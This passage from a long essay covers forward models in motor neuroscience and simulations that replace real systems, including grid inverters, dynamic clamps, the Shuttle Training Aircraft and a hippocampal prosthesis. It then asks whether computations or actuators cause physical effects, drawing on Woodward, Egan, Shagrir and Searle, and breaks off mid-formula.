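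That reversal, called an after-effect, matters most because people who had only learned to stiffen their arms would have moved straight once the force was removed. *Catch trials in force field learning influence adaptation and consolidation* reports that after-effects start small, grow with practice and then level off, as expected if the brain is gradually learning the force. *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements* describes the change as an internal model adapting to the arm and the force together.

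The brain could, however, have adjusted an inverse model instead of a forward model. An inverse model works out the command needed for a desired movement, as the F-35's control law does. A person who has learned to push left against a rightward force will veer left when the force disappears, whether or not the brain predicts what the hand will feel. *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?* (2022) also questions the usual assumption that people learn to compensate for the force, and argues that they may redirect the movement instead.

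Miall and colleagues tested prediction more directly by disturbing the cerebellum, which many neuroscientists regard as a likely site for forward models. Each participant moved the right hand slowly to the right, out of sight, until a tone signalled a quick reach to a remembered target. On half the trials, a magnetic coil delivered three pulses to the side of the cerebellum, 50, 100 and 150 ms after the tone. If the cerebellum updates the brain's estimate of the hand's position, the pulses should make the brain plan the reach from a position the hand has already left.

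In 32 people, the pulses turned the start of the reach clockwise by 5.1° on average, the direction expected if the estimate of the hand's position was too far to the left. Miall and colleagues then traced the hand's path backwards to find a starting point that would explain the angle. The hand had been at that point, about 4 cm back, 138 ms earlier. In a group of 13 who began by moving left, the error went the other way, and the same calculation gave 134 ms. When the hand was stationary before the reach, so that even an old estimate would have been right, the pulses had little effect on the direction of the reach.

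These controls make the experiment hard to explain without some kind of prediction. If the pulses had disrupted how the brain produces commands, the reach from a stationary start should have suffered too. The 138 ms interval is less certain, because the pulses startled people into reacting about 93 ms sooner, and 138 ms is only modestly longer than that. A loud noise startled people similarly without turning the reach, which suggests that startle did not cause the turn. Miall and colleagues could not tell whether the estimate had frozen or the brain had fallen back on old sensory signals. Either way, the result provides little evidence about whether the cerebellum uses an articulated model or a table.

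Recent work has concentrated on the timing of activity in the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. *Stage-dependent cerebrocerebellar communication during sensorimotor processing* (2025) reports that cortical activity slightly precedes cerebellar activity while a movement is being prepared, and that the order largely reverses once the movement starts. The cortex may therefore be sending the cerebellum a copy of its command and getting a prediction back, but the same order could arise if the cortex sent a goal and the cerebellum returned part of the command. *Temporal dynamics between the whisker sensorimotor cortex and the olivocerebellar module* (2026) measured such delays in awake mice. Signals from a stimulus to the whisker pad reached both the sensory cortex and the cerebellum after about 3 ms, while signals that began in the motor cortex took longer to engage the cerebellum. The paper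 labels its forward-model interpretation as hypothetical.

Damage to the cerebellum may help to separate the possibilities. *Modeling framework disentangles cerebellar mechanisms in speech feedback control* (2026) models speech in people with cerebellar degeneration. One of its hypotheses is that a less certain forward model makes the brain give more weight to auditory feedback, so that speakers overcorrect. The framework treats noise in the motor commands as a separate mechanism, so it can be used to test which of the two accounts for a patient's speech, which force-field experiments usually leave unresolved.

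### Is the forward model a separate part of the brain?

In 2014 the psychologist Martin Pickering and the philosopher Andy Clark contrasted two views of how forward models fit into the brain. An auxiliary forward model is extra circuitry that runs alongside the systems for perception and action and receives a copy of the motor command. With an integral forward model, prediction is part of how the brain perceives and acts.

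The best-known integral account is active inference, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency* (2025) describes it as a single framework in which perception and action both minimise variational free energy, roughly a measure of how badly the brain's predictions fit its sensory signals. The brain can improve the fit by revising a prediction or by moving so that the prediction comes true. To bend an arm, it predicts the sensations of a bent arm, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations occur. The predictive controller in the Indiana house similarly sent its forecast of the indoor temperature to the thermostat as the setting. On this account the prediction serves as the motor command, so there is no separate command to copy.

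Miall's result fits the auxiliary view slightly better, because disturbing one region seemed to leave the reach intact apart from its out-of-date starting point. But an integral system can also have specialised parts, and Miall and colleagues suspect that the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, stores the estimate that the cerebellum updates. *Brain Dynamics Underlying Reaching Movements Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses active inference to analyse reaching, but still attributes to the cerebellum forward models that update motor commands. It may be hard to tell the two views apart by locating brain activity. Grush's theory falls between them, because his emulator receives an efference copy, as an auxiliary model does, but also interprets sensory signals during ordinary perception.

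Other critics deny that the brain contains such models at all. Anthony Chemero and other philosophers influenced by van Gelder's discussion of the Watt governor hold that the joint dynamics of body and surroundings can explain skilled behaviour without representations. *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2018) describes a two-legged machine that walks down a slope with no motors, sensors or electronics. With a few motors and simple reflexes, it can also walk on level ground. The length and weight of its legs largely replace a controller.

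Balasubramaniam (2004), in *Redundancy in the nervous system*, argues that Grush's assumptions are biologically infeasible. Mangalam (2025), in *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, gives a much longer list of objections, two of which matter most here. The first is that a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit any behaviour, so a good fit does not show that the brain contains the model. The second is that researchers use "internal model" to mean a metaphor, a mathematical tool or a mechanism in the brain, and switch between these meanings when criticised.

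The first objection weakens Wolpert's result, which rests on a fitted curve. It has much less force against Miall's, because the forward-model account predicted that the error would reverse for leftward movements and largely vanish for a still hand, and either prediction could have failed. The second objection is fair, but Grush partly avoids it by making his articulated emulator a specific claim about mechanism. Neuroscientists could refute it by finding that no neural activity tracks the arm's variables in the way it requires. The theory still lacks evidence at that level of detail. Legged machines don't help much with this dispute, because Grush's case concerns fast, aimed movements, and sensory feedback arrives too late to guide their early stages.

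### Off-line use as the mark of a representation

A sceptic could accept all the evidence from reaching and still refuse to call the predicting circuit a representation, because it might be just another part of the dynamics, like the governor's arms. According to the Edinburgh slides, however, the representational description explains features of the circuit. If a unit in an emulator stands for changes in the elbow's angle, that explains why the unit has its particular connections and why a different circuit could do the same job.

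Clark and Grush (1999), in *Towards a Cognitive Robotics*, had looked for a more demanding test of internal representation, one that could answer van Gelder and other sceptics while accepting much of their picture of how animals and robots behave. Their example was the emulator, which substitutes for the arm's signals until they arrive. A brain that can also run the emulator with the arm disconnected can use it to plan. Hoffmann and Pfeifer quote Clark and Grush's description of the simplest such creature as one able, in Karl Popper's phrase, to "let its hypotheses die in its stead". Murphy did this whenever its imagined arm hit an obstacle while its real arm stayed still.

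Off-line use is a good test of representation because a state that guides planning about an arm that is not moving can't be merely responding to the arm's movement. By contrast, nobody can tell from the behaviour of the governor while it turns whether its arms stand for the engine's speed or merely respond to it. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) likewise reserves the word "representation", in its strong sense, for stand-ins that an animal can use when it cannot use or sense the body itself.

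On this view, a model becomes cognitive because the brain can uncouple it from the body. This is nearly the opposite of the idea that coupling turns a simulation into what it simulates. Coupled or not, the emulator does not become an arm. It helps control the arm during a reach and moves nothing during imagery.

The strongest evidence for forward models is not evidence of representation by Clark and Grush's test. Miall's pulses disrupted an estimate that ran about 138 ms ahead of the senses during a real movement, but that estimate might never run at any other time. According to the slides, a forward model that always runs just ahead of action and can't be disconnected might still count as a representation, provided somebody can show that it stands in for the arm and does not just carry information about it. Evidence that passes the test has to come from imagery, where it is less direct.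 Scans show that the cerebellum is active in both imagined and real movements, but not that the same circuit makes the predictions in both.

The test may also be too broad. The slides quote an earlier paper in which Grush says that cognitive agents are "exactly those which can selectively couple" to the real environment or to a model of it. The predictive controller for the water tank fits this description because it tries out plans with the pump disconnected and then sends a command to the real pump, but few people would call it a cognitive agent. The slides also suggest a narrower definition, on which cognition requires an autonomous system with goals of its own and some form of feeling. That excludes the tank controller, but then off-line use shows only that a system has a representation, and whether it has a mind depends mostly on the other requirements.

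Clark and Grush argue that uncoupling is not enough for cognition, because the inner model gets its content from engaging with the world. The slides summarize their position as "coupling + offline use = cognition". Murphy's grid could represent its workspace because it had first learned from the real arm and camera. *Representation* (2004), a commentary on Grush's theory, raises the related question of how an emulation can be right or wrong, as a representation must be able to be. With the senses disconnected, nothing corrects the emulator, so an error can last as long as the imagining. The error shows up only when Murphy reconnects its arm and hits a block that the imagined arm had avoided.

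## Running models that take the place of what they model

Grush's emulator fills in for the arm's sensory signals only until they arrive. In some other systems, a running model replaces the thing it models, so the real signals never arrive. Electronics can replace a generator on a power grid this way, and a computer can replace a channel in the membrane of a living cell. These cases challenge Searle's rainstorm remark more than the thermostat did. A thermostat only has to control, so it is not very surprising that a simulated one can do the job. A generator is more like the house in the laboratory rig, which provided no shelter when simulated.

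### Inverters with a simulated rotor

In a conventional power station, a turbine turns a heavy rotor whose magnetic field generates an alternating voltage. The generators on a grid turn in step, so the grid's frequency follows the speed of their rotors. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators have to supply more power than their turbines put in. The difference comes from the kinetic energy of the rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Heavy rotors slow down more gradually, and this inertia gives operators time to find more power. Solar panels and batteries have no rotors and feed the grid through inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current electronically.

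Engineers can program an inverter to respond as if it had a rotor, and they call the result a virtual synchronous machine. Its software solves the swing equation, which is Newton's second law applied to a rotor. In *Safety Filter for Limiting the Current of Grid-Forming Matrix Modular Multilevel Converters* (2025) the equation is

2*H* d*ω*/d*t* = (*p*ᵣ − *p*) − *K*(*ω* − *ω*ₘ),

where *ω* is the inverter's frequency and *p* the power it delivers, both as fractions of their rated values. The reference power *p*ᵣ replaces the power of the turbine. The last term damps oscillations by comparing *ω* with the measured frequency of the grid, *ω*ₘ. The inertia constant *H* is the number of seconds for which the rotor's kinetic energy could supply the full rated power.

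Suppose a 100 MW inverter with *H* = 4 and no damping is connected to a 50 Hz grid, and the grid's frequency starts to fall by 0.625 Hz, or 1.25%, per second. The simulated rotor briefly keeps its old speed, so the inverter's voltage gets ahead of the grid's, which pushes extra power into the grid. A sensor measures the extra power, the equation lowers *ω*, and the inverter soon slows at the same rate as the grid. By then it is delivering 2 × 4 × 0.0125 = 0.1 of its rated power, or 10 MW, on top of its normal output, as a real generator with the same *H* would.

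That comes to 10 MJ in one second. The real generator takes this energy from the 400 MJ stored in its rotor. The simulated rotor stores none, so *Sizing of Energy Storage System for Virtual Inertia Emulation* (2022) adds a battery to a solar installation's inverter to supply it. If the battery is flat, the software can still solve the equation correctly, but the grid gets no energy from the battery.

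The virtual machine doesn't have to copy the original closely. *A Novel Tunable Controller for Grid Forming Converters towards Critical Services Application* (2025) notes that some designs leave out part of a generator's dynamics, though all include some form of the swing equation. It also notes that the designer of a virtual machine can choose its damping, which is fixed in a real one. The designer can choose *H* too. With *H* = 8, the inverter in the example would deliver 20 MW if the battery could supply it.

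Current is a stricter limit than energy. A generator can briefly deliver several times its rated current, but an inverter's transistors would overheat, so most inverters stop at slightly more than the rated current. *An Effective Current Limiting Strategy to Enhance Transient Stability* (2024) describes three kinds of limiter, which differ in the part of the current they preserve when they cut it. Suppose that a nearby short circuit halves the power the inverter can deliver. The equation then has a surplus of 0.5, so the simulated rotor speeds up by 3.1 Hz per second, and after 0.2 seconds it is 22.5° ahead of the grid. A real rotor also speeds up during a short circuit, but when the fault ends, the large angle makes the generator deliver a large current, which pulls the rotor back into step. An inverter's limiter withholds some of that current, so the simulated rotor may run further ahead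 until the inverter loses step.

*Grid-friendly Matching Control of Synchronous Machines by DC/AC Converters* (2022) mentions a proposal to replace the rotor with a supercapacitor, a device that stores electric charge, rather than with a simulation. A capacitor's voltage falls as it gives up energy, much as a rotor's speed does. In that research, the supercapacitor made the system more stable than a virtual rotor did.

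### Computed currents in a living neuron

The inside of a resting neuron is several tens of millivolts negative relative to the outside. Ion channels, which are proteins with a pore, let charged atoms through the cell's membrane and so change this voltage. For the simplest kind, the current is

*I* = *g*(*V* − *E*),

where *V* is the membrane voltage, *g* is the conductance, which measures how easily current flows, and *E* is the reversal potential, the voltage at which the net current is zero.

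In a dynamic clamp, an electrode measures *V*, a computer calculates the current that missing channels would carry, and an electrode injects that current into the cell. With a conductance of 10 nS (nanosiemens), a membrane at −60 mV and a reversal potential of 0 mV, the calculated current is −600 pA (picoamperes), where the minus sign means that the current flows inward. As the injection drives the membrane towards zero, the computer reduces the current, to −400 pA at −40 mV. *The background sodium leak channel NALCN is a major controlling factor*, which applied the method to pituitary cells, contrasts it with the older technique of injecting a constant current, which does not adjust to the cell's response.

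The loop has to be fast because a neuron's voltage can rise by 200 mV per millisecond when it fires. A computer that updates every 100 microseconds, as in *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends*, may therefore use a voltage that is off by 20 mV. For a conductance of 50 nS, that produces an error of 1,000 pA. The rig in *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs* updated every 25 microseconds, which cuts the error to a quarter. The electrode also distorts the voltage reading while it carries current, and *Corticothalamic Synaptic Noise as a Mechanism for Selective Attention in Thalamic Neurons* describes software that removes this distortion during the experiment.

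The neuron actually fires in response to the computed current. In *Complex excitability and "flipping" of granule cells*, neuroscientists "added" sodium and potassium channels to 17 neurons and counted the impulses. Ten cells responded best with a sodium conductance of 50 nS, four with 100 nS and two with 10 nS. The paper acknowledges that "added" is loose wording, because a dynamic clamp mimics the effects of extra channels without putting any in the membrane.

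The missing channels matter for some purposes. A current of 600 pA carries about 3.7 million elementary charges in a millisecond. Real channels would carry that charge as particular ions, such as sodium, but the electrode delivers it with whatever ions are in its own solution. This hardly affects the voltage, but it matters a great deal for calcium, because calcium that enters the end of a nerve fibre makes the cell release its chemical signal. A computed calcium current would shift the voltage there without bringing in any calcium. Drugs that block channels would also have no effect on the computed ones. Real channels lie all over the cell, while the electrode injects current at one point, so distant branches of the neuron may hardly respond.

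Some experimenters have used models to replace whole neurons as well as channels. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* traces the method to the early 1990s, when researchers made two-way connections between living neurons and model ones. *Slow Noise* describes a circuit in which a living neuron and a simulated neuron inhibit each other through computed synapses. Philosophers have imagined extending such replacements to an entire brain, a thought experiment used in arguments about consciousness.

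### An aircraft that handles like another

A control law that cancels an aircraft's own way of rolling can put another aircraft's in its place. The invented aircraft from the discussion of flight obeyed d*p*/d*t* = −2*p* + 10*d*, where *p* is the roll rate and *d* the aileron angle. Suppose that a pilot needs practice on a heavier aircraft, which responds to a stick movement *s* according to

d*p*/d*t* = −0.8*p* + 3*s*.

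The computer calculates this acceleration from the measured roll rate and solves the lighter aircraft's equation for the aileron angle that would produce it:

*d* = (−0.8*p* + 3*s* + 2*p*)/10 = 0.12*p* + 0.3*s*.

The lighter aircraft then rolls like the heavier one. With the stick held at 0.1 rad, its roll rate settles at 0.375 rad/s with a time constant of 1.25 seconds. Direct control of the ailerons would give 0.5 rad/s and a time constant of 0.5 seconds. The computer uses a model of the lighter aircraft to cancel that aircraft's own behaviour and a model of the heavier one to produce the behaviour the pilot feels.

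NASA trained astronauts to land the Space Shuttle in Shuttle Training Aircraft, four Gulfstream II business jets modified to fly like the orbiter. The orbiter returned from space as a heavy glider with a lot of drag, and its crew had only one attempt at the runway. In the jet, the trainee had a copy of the orbiter's controls and view, and a computer moved the jet's control surfaces so that it responded as the orbiter would. To match the orbiter's descent angle of about 20°, compared with 3° for an airliner, the jet flew with its main wheels down and its engines in reverse thrust.

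The jet's descent and accelerations were real, whereas NASA's ground simulator for the same crews could only approximate them by moving a cockpit on motorised legs with limited travel. Unlike an orbiter, the jet had no heat shield and could not have reached space. It could also imitate only responses within its own abilities. If the invented aircraft had to imitate a nimble fighter with d*p*/d*t* = −4*p* + 60*s*, a stick movement of 0.1 rad would require an aileron angle of 34°, which is more than most ailerons can reach.

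Each practice landing ended when the trainee's eyes were about 32 feet above the runway, where they would be at touchdown in the orbiter. The orbiter's cockpit was much higher above its wheels than the jet's, so the jet's wheels were still about 20 feet in the air. The instructor then took over and climbed away. NASA had chosen to copy the pilot's eye height at touchdown but not the contact with the runway, so the trainee practised everything up to the moment of landing.

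The Shuttle orbiter also had a fly-by-wire system, so its handling depended partly on software. That may be why an aircraft with a different airframe could handle the same way.

### A model of part of the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, is necessary for forming new memories of events. One of its main pathways runs from a region called CA3 to a region called CA1, which sends signals on to the rest of the brain. In *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory*, Berger, Hampson and colleagues (2011) aimed to replace failed circuitry with artificial connections that the remaining healthy circuitry could recognise. Their device records the firing of CA3 cells, computes how CA1 cells would normally fire in response, and stimulates CA1 in that pattern.

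The computation uses a model with many inputs and outputs, fitted to recordings. According to the review *Memory Prosthesis*, the model turns the incoming impulses into a voltage, adds the after-effect of the cell's own last impulse and some random noise, and produces an output impulse if the total crosses a threshold. The review also reports that rats with chemical damage to the CA3–CA1 connection succeeded on a memory task more than 90% of the time with the device and less than 50% without it.

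*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reported the first human trial. The eight participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The researchers recorded each patient's CA3 and CA1 cells during a memory task and fitted a model to that patient. In a later session, the computer stimulated CA1 on randomly selected trials while the patient looked at an image. After a short delay, the patient had to pick that image out from several others. A separate test measured recognition up to 75 minutes later.

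Performance was 37% better than the baseline in the short-delay test and 35% better in the longer one. These are relative gains, so a patient who scored 50% without stimulation would score about 68% with it. The trial is a poor example of replacement because the patients' own CA3 and CA1 were working. In Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), Hampson describes the stimulation "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it". The damaged rats are a closer example of replacement.

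*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) analysed a larger group of 25 patients, some of whom had earlier head injuries. A third of the trials had no stimulation, a third used a pattern supplied by the model, and a third used a pattern that was random or belonged to the wrong kind of image. The figures below give the share of images later recognised correctly by the patients whose stimulation came from the CA3–CA1 model.

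| Memory before the trial | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired (5 patients) | 54.9% | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| Normal (6 patients) | 77.1% | 88.2% | 73.3% |

The random patterns are the useful control because they delivered electricity to the same places. They did not help, so the benefit seems to depend on the pattern. But the groups are very small, and the paper lists 13 patients who received this kind of stimulation but reports results for only 11. Three patients with a serious head injury and normal memory gained nothing.

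Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, then tried stimulation without a running model. They used the recordings to prepare a fixed pattern for each of five categories of image, such as animals or tools. On some trials, they played the pattern for the image's category for four seconds, starting when the image appeared. Recognition was significantly better in 9 of the 67 combinations of patient and category and significantly worse in 5. When the pattern came from the wrong category, recognition was better in 7 combinations and worse in 9. Five of the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain improved in at least one category.

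The study is too small for a reliable comparison between a live simulation and a recording. Each patient saw only six or seven images per category with the matching pattern, and Roeder and colleagues put the study's statistical power at about 10%, so it would miss about nine out of ten real effects of the expected size. Reviewers are cautious about the whole field. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, write that nobody has yet established whether the first trial's result holds for larger groups and other tasks, and *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current approaches "still largely exploratory".

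Even a perfect version of the device would leave out much of what CA3 does. CA3 cells connect to one another as well as to CA1, and *Advances in neuroprostheses* credits the connections within CA3 with associating new items and completing a memory from a fragment. The model only maps one region's firing to another's. The device also stimulates through at most 16 channels, and each pulse affects many cells around an electrode besides the one whose firing the model predicted.

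### The interface rule

In all four systems, the model connects to its surroundings at an interface, the set of points where the original and its surroundings acted on each other. For a generator, the interface is mainly its electrical terminals, and for an ion channel it is the voltage and current at the membrane. The cases suggest that a property of the original carries over to the running model if the relation between inputs and outputs at the interface determines it, but not if it depends on what lies behind the interface.

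| System | Carries over | Does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual synchronous machine | Extra power when the frequency falls | A spinning mass and its stored energy |
| Dynamic clamp | The current at each voltage | Particular ions passing through a protein |
| Shuttle Training Aircraft | The response to the stick; the accelerations | The orbiter's weight and heat shield |
| Hippocampal prosthesis | Roughly, CA1's firing for a given CA3 input | CA3's own associations and pattern completion |

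The rule also fits the earlier cases. Control is a relation between readings and commands, so the thermostat code could control a room. The laboratory rig could replace a house for a heat pump, which interacts with the house only through the air that passes between them, but not for the occupants, who live on the other side of that interface.

Anything that touches a device only at its terminals can respond only to what happens there, so it responds in the same way to two devices with the same terminal behaviour. This rule is simple, but it can be hard to tell whether a given property depends only on terminal behaviour, partly because one word can refer to different properties. Grid engineers often use "inertia" for the extra power that a machine delivers when the frequency changes, and an inverter can have that. In mechanics, the word means the resistance of a mass to acceleration, and the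 simulated rotor has no mass. Whether the inverter has inertia therefore depends on which meaning is intended.

A 100 MW inverter and a 100 MW generator with the same *H* respond in the same way to a small drop in frequency. The generator's stored energy and its tolerance of high currents affect what happens at the terminals only when the disturbance is large or long. A model can therefore share a property with the original over a limited range, and an engineer who has tested only mild cases won't know where the range ends. The rule has to cover the whole relation between inputs and outputs over time, including rare conditions.

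Calcium raises a different problem, which concerns the interface between the model and the cell. A real calcium channel changes the voltage and brings in calcium, but the dynamic clamp reproduces only the voltage change. Neuroscientists can also release calcium inside a cell with a flash of light, so a more elaborate rig could supply some of the missing calcium whenever the computed channel opened. The artificial pancreas has a similar gap, since it doses insulin but has no outlet for digestive enzymes. In both cases, engineers could in principle add the missing connection. The inverter is different because no added connection would give it a spinning rotor, so engineers would have to attach a real one.

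Someone who shares Searle's view could object that the rule only describes successful imitation. An undetected forged banknote buys the same groceries as a genuine one, but it is still a forgery. The rule gives the right answer here, because whether a note is genuine depends on who printed it and not on the exchange at the till. But if understanding is more like being genuine than like buying groceries, even a perfect relation at the interface will not produce it. The four engineering cases don't show which it is like.

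Remembering is the closest any of these models comes to a mental process, but the patient, whose brain is almost entirely biological, is the one who recognises the photograph, just as the neuron is what fires in a dynamic clamp. The device supplies one signal along the way. If that signal were good enough, the rule would predict that the rest of the brain could form the memory as usual, and the results in damaged rats are some evidence for this. With this design, the device itself probably doesn't remember anything, because a fitted model whose settings stay the same from one image to the next keeps almost no trace of what the patient saw.

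## Do the real effects belong to the computation or to the actuators?

Each model that replaced its original needed hardware to act on the world. The inverter had a battery, the computed ion channel had an electrode, and the Shuttle Training Aircraft had a jet's control surfaces. A sceptic could say that the hardware, not the simulation, produced all the real effects.

The roll autopilot makes the sceptic's case clearest, because the same program can run on a test bench and in an aircraft. On the bench, the flight computer sends its aileron command of 0.1 rad to a second computer that simulates the aircraft. In flight, it sends the same command to a hydraulic actuator. If the bench copies the aircraft's sensor signals so well that every voltage inside the flight computer is the same in both runs, the computation can't explain why only the run in flight moves a wing.

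This argument shows that the computation isn't enough to move a wing by itself, but the computation could still be a cause of the movement. Striking a match in air causes it to light, even though striking one in a vacuum does not.

### Three candidates for the credit

One answer attributes the real effects to the actuator and its energy supply. Suppose that turning the aileron through 0.1 rad takes 100 joules, and that the command is a current of 10 milliamperes at 5 volts for a tenth of a second. The command carries 0.005 joules, so the hydraulic pump supplies 20,000 times as much energy as the computer. Another answer attributes the effects to the whole coupled system, including the sensors and the aircraft. A third attributes them to the computation, because it determines which movement occurs.

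*Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward, 2007) distinguishes two approaches to causation that correspond to the energy answer and the difference answer. In causal process theories, a physical process, such as a transfer of energy, connects the cause to the effect, while in difference-making theories, the effect would change if the cause did. If only the supply of energy counted, the pilot of a fly-by-wire aircraft would not move the ailerons either, since her push on the stick supplies almost none of the energy that moves them.

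### Changing one part at a time

Engineers can test the answers by changing either the program or the actuator and keeping the other the same. In each row below, the computer receives the same signals as before.

| Program | Actuator | Aileron |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hydraulic | 0.1 rad |
| Original with its sign reversed | Hydraulic | −0.1 rad |
| Original | Electric motor with the same travel | 0.1 rad |
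| Original | Hydraulic, with half the travel | 0.05 rad |
| Original | Hydraulic, without pressure | No movement |

The program and the actuator both make a difference, but which one explains an effect depends on the cases being compared. During a normal flight, the hydraulic pressure stays nearly constant while the commands change many times a second, so the commands, not the pressure, explain why the aileron went up at one moment and down at the next. If the hydraulics fail on the next flight, the pressure explains why the aileron moved on one flight and not on the other. As Woodward puts it, a cause makes a difference compared with "some appropriately chosen alternative". The two runs in the bench puzzle use the same program, so the program can't explain the difference between them.

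A third change is to a sensor. Suppose the bank instrument sticks at an error of 0.5 rad, and the autopilot is the simple box that multiplies this error by 0.2. The box keeps the aileron at 0.1 rad, the roll rate settles at 0.5 rad/s, and the aircraft rolls all the way over about every 13 seconds. The program and the actuator are unchanged, but the aircraft no longer holds its bank angle. Holding it takes the whole loop, so that effect belongs to the whole system, though the command still explains the aileron's position at each moment.

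Some medical trials have tested this with real equipment by changing the computation that controls it. The Cambridge artificial pancreas controlled glucose better than a pump and sensor without its program. In a very small group of patients with impaired memory, the hippocampal model's stimulation pattern improved memory, while a random pattern did not. The pump and the electrode alone cannot explain these results.

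Brains depend on actuators too. Anaesthetists use drugs that block the signal from nerve to muscle. If a patient were awake under such a drug and tried to raise an arm, the brain could send the usual command and the arm would stay still. We still count the brain as a cause when an unparalysed person raises an arm. So a computer's need for an actuator can't by itself rule it out as a cause of movement, because the same reasoning would rule out the brain.

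The comparison is imperfect because the bench sends back signals as if the wing had moved, whereas the patient soon feels that the arm has not. The patient can still think and may feel pain. Thinking, unlike raising an arm, apparently doesn't require working muscles. The comparison doesn't establish whether a program on a bench has anything like the patient's thoughts.

### Is it the same computation on the bench and in the air?

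The puzzle arises only if the flight computer performs the same computation in both places. On a narrow account, only a system's inner workings determine which computation it performs, while on a wide account its surroundings also matter.

The philosopher Frances Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) argues for a narrow account, in which a computational theory treats two mechanisms as the same if they compute the same mathematical function with the same algorithm. One of her examples is the part of the visual system that calculates depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. If light travelled along bent paths, this part would produce the same mathematical output, but that output would no longer give the depth of anything. The computation would therefore enable the animal to see only in some environments. Similarly, the flight computer computes the same function on the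 bench as in flight, although on the bench it isn't flying anything.

Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* uses the example of an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output voltage is high if either input is high, and otherwise low. Engineers could connect the gate to two pressure sensors and a robot arm in two ways. In the first, a pressed sensor sends a high voltage and the arm moves when the output is high. In the second, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage and the arm moves when the output is low.

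| Sensors pressed | First wiring | Second wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Low, low → low: arm still | High, high → high: arm still |
| One | High, low → high: arm moves | Low, high → high: arm still |
| Both | High, high → high: arm moves | Low, low → low: arm moves |

The gate is physically the same in both cases, but the first arm moves because the gate computes OR, and the second because it computes AND. Shagrir concludes that which function the gate computes depends on something outside it, which he thinks is what its voltages represent. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf likewise hold that a system's physical behaviour does not determine which function it computes, except in special cases.

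In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan says that the relevant outside facts are causal. One wiring sends a high voltage where the other sends a low one, and the gate's response to each voltage depends on its internal organisation. She thinks that once we know those responses, nothing remains for meaning to settle. This explains both arms. But the voltage description doesn't determine whether the gate computes OR or AND, and Egan's theory is supposed to identify the mathematical function. Shagrir had warned that dropping the function from the theory would undermine her account.

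Gualtiero Piccinini also identifies computations without appealing to meaning. In *Computation without Representation*, he identifies a system's computation by the functional properties that a mechanistic explanation describes. This leaves open whether the system's surroundings help determine those functions. *Miscomputing Individualistically* argues that Piccinini's theory can be combined with a narrow account, though it describes the wide account as dominant. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) argue that Piccinini's approach can't handle another of Shagrir's examples, a system with three stable states, and propose a wide account based on functions.

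The disagreement matters less than it seems for the flight computer. The bench engineers copy the aircraft's signals, so a larger roll-rate signal stands for a faster roll both on the bench and in the aircraft, and the computer calculates the same function even by Shagrir's standard. A stricter wide account might count the real aileron as part of the output and conclude that the two runs are different computations, but this would not change the table of programs and actuators. The choice of account matters more for someone who thinks that a property such as understanding depends only on the computation, because on a narrow account connecting an actuator could then never add or remove that property.

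### Whether symbols can cause anything

Searle attacks the third answer more directly. His Chinese room was meant to show that symbols don't provide their own meaning. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argues that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol, since a voltage is a 1 only because somebody counts it as a 1. He concludes that the 1s and 0s have no causal powers, and that a running program has none beyond those of the material it runs on.

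Searle sees a difficulty for this view. People often explain what happens when they press a key by saying that the computer is running the text editor vi rather than emacs. He replies that people who say this are reporting only that something produced a certain pattern, or that a programmer arranged it. He compares it to explaining why a book opens as it does by saying that the book is *Anna Karenina*.

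The comparison with a novel is weak because a novel doesn't respond to its reader. Someone who knows that the computer is running vi can predict what a key will do before anyone presses it. Searle is right that a program adds no extra force to the electronics, since replacing vi with emacs means changing the charges in the computer's memory. But if engineers ran the autopilot's control law on a different processor, most of the voltages would differ and the aileron would still go to the same place. The program is therefore sometimes a better guide to the effect than the voltages are.

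One might still worry that the voltages cause the effects and the program doesn't. According to the exclusion principle, if a physical cause is enough for an effect, a higher-level property that depends on that cause can't also cause the effect. Christian List and Peter Menzies argued that this principle is false if causes are difference-makers. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account and doubts that conclusion, so the question remains open.

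Searle says that we define thermostats by the physical effects they produce and computers by the assignment of 0s and 1s, so his argument about computers does not apply to thermostats. Even if he is right about computers, a box that reads a thermometer and turns on the furnace still controls the temperature.

Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy*. He distinguishes vehicle causality, which comes from a symbol's physical carrier, from content causality, which comes from its meaning. A logic gate switches because its voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch in the same way if the symbol meant nothing. He adds that the same sequence of voltages could be a melody, the melody played backwards, or a stream of stock prices, depending on who interprets it.

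According to *Computation in Context* (2024), few philosophers now accept that computational descriptions are trivial, and the usual response is to restrict what counts as running a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer one such restriction. A physical system *L* implements a computational model *H* if

translate(run *L* after a change) = run *H* after the translated change

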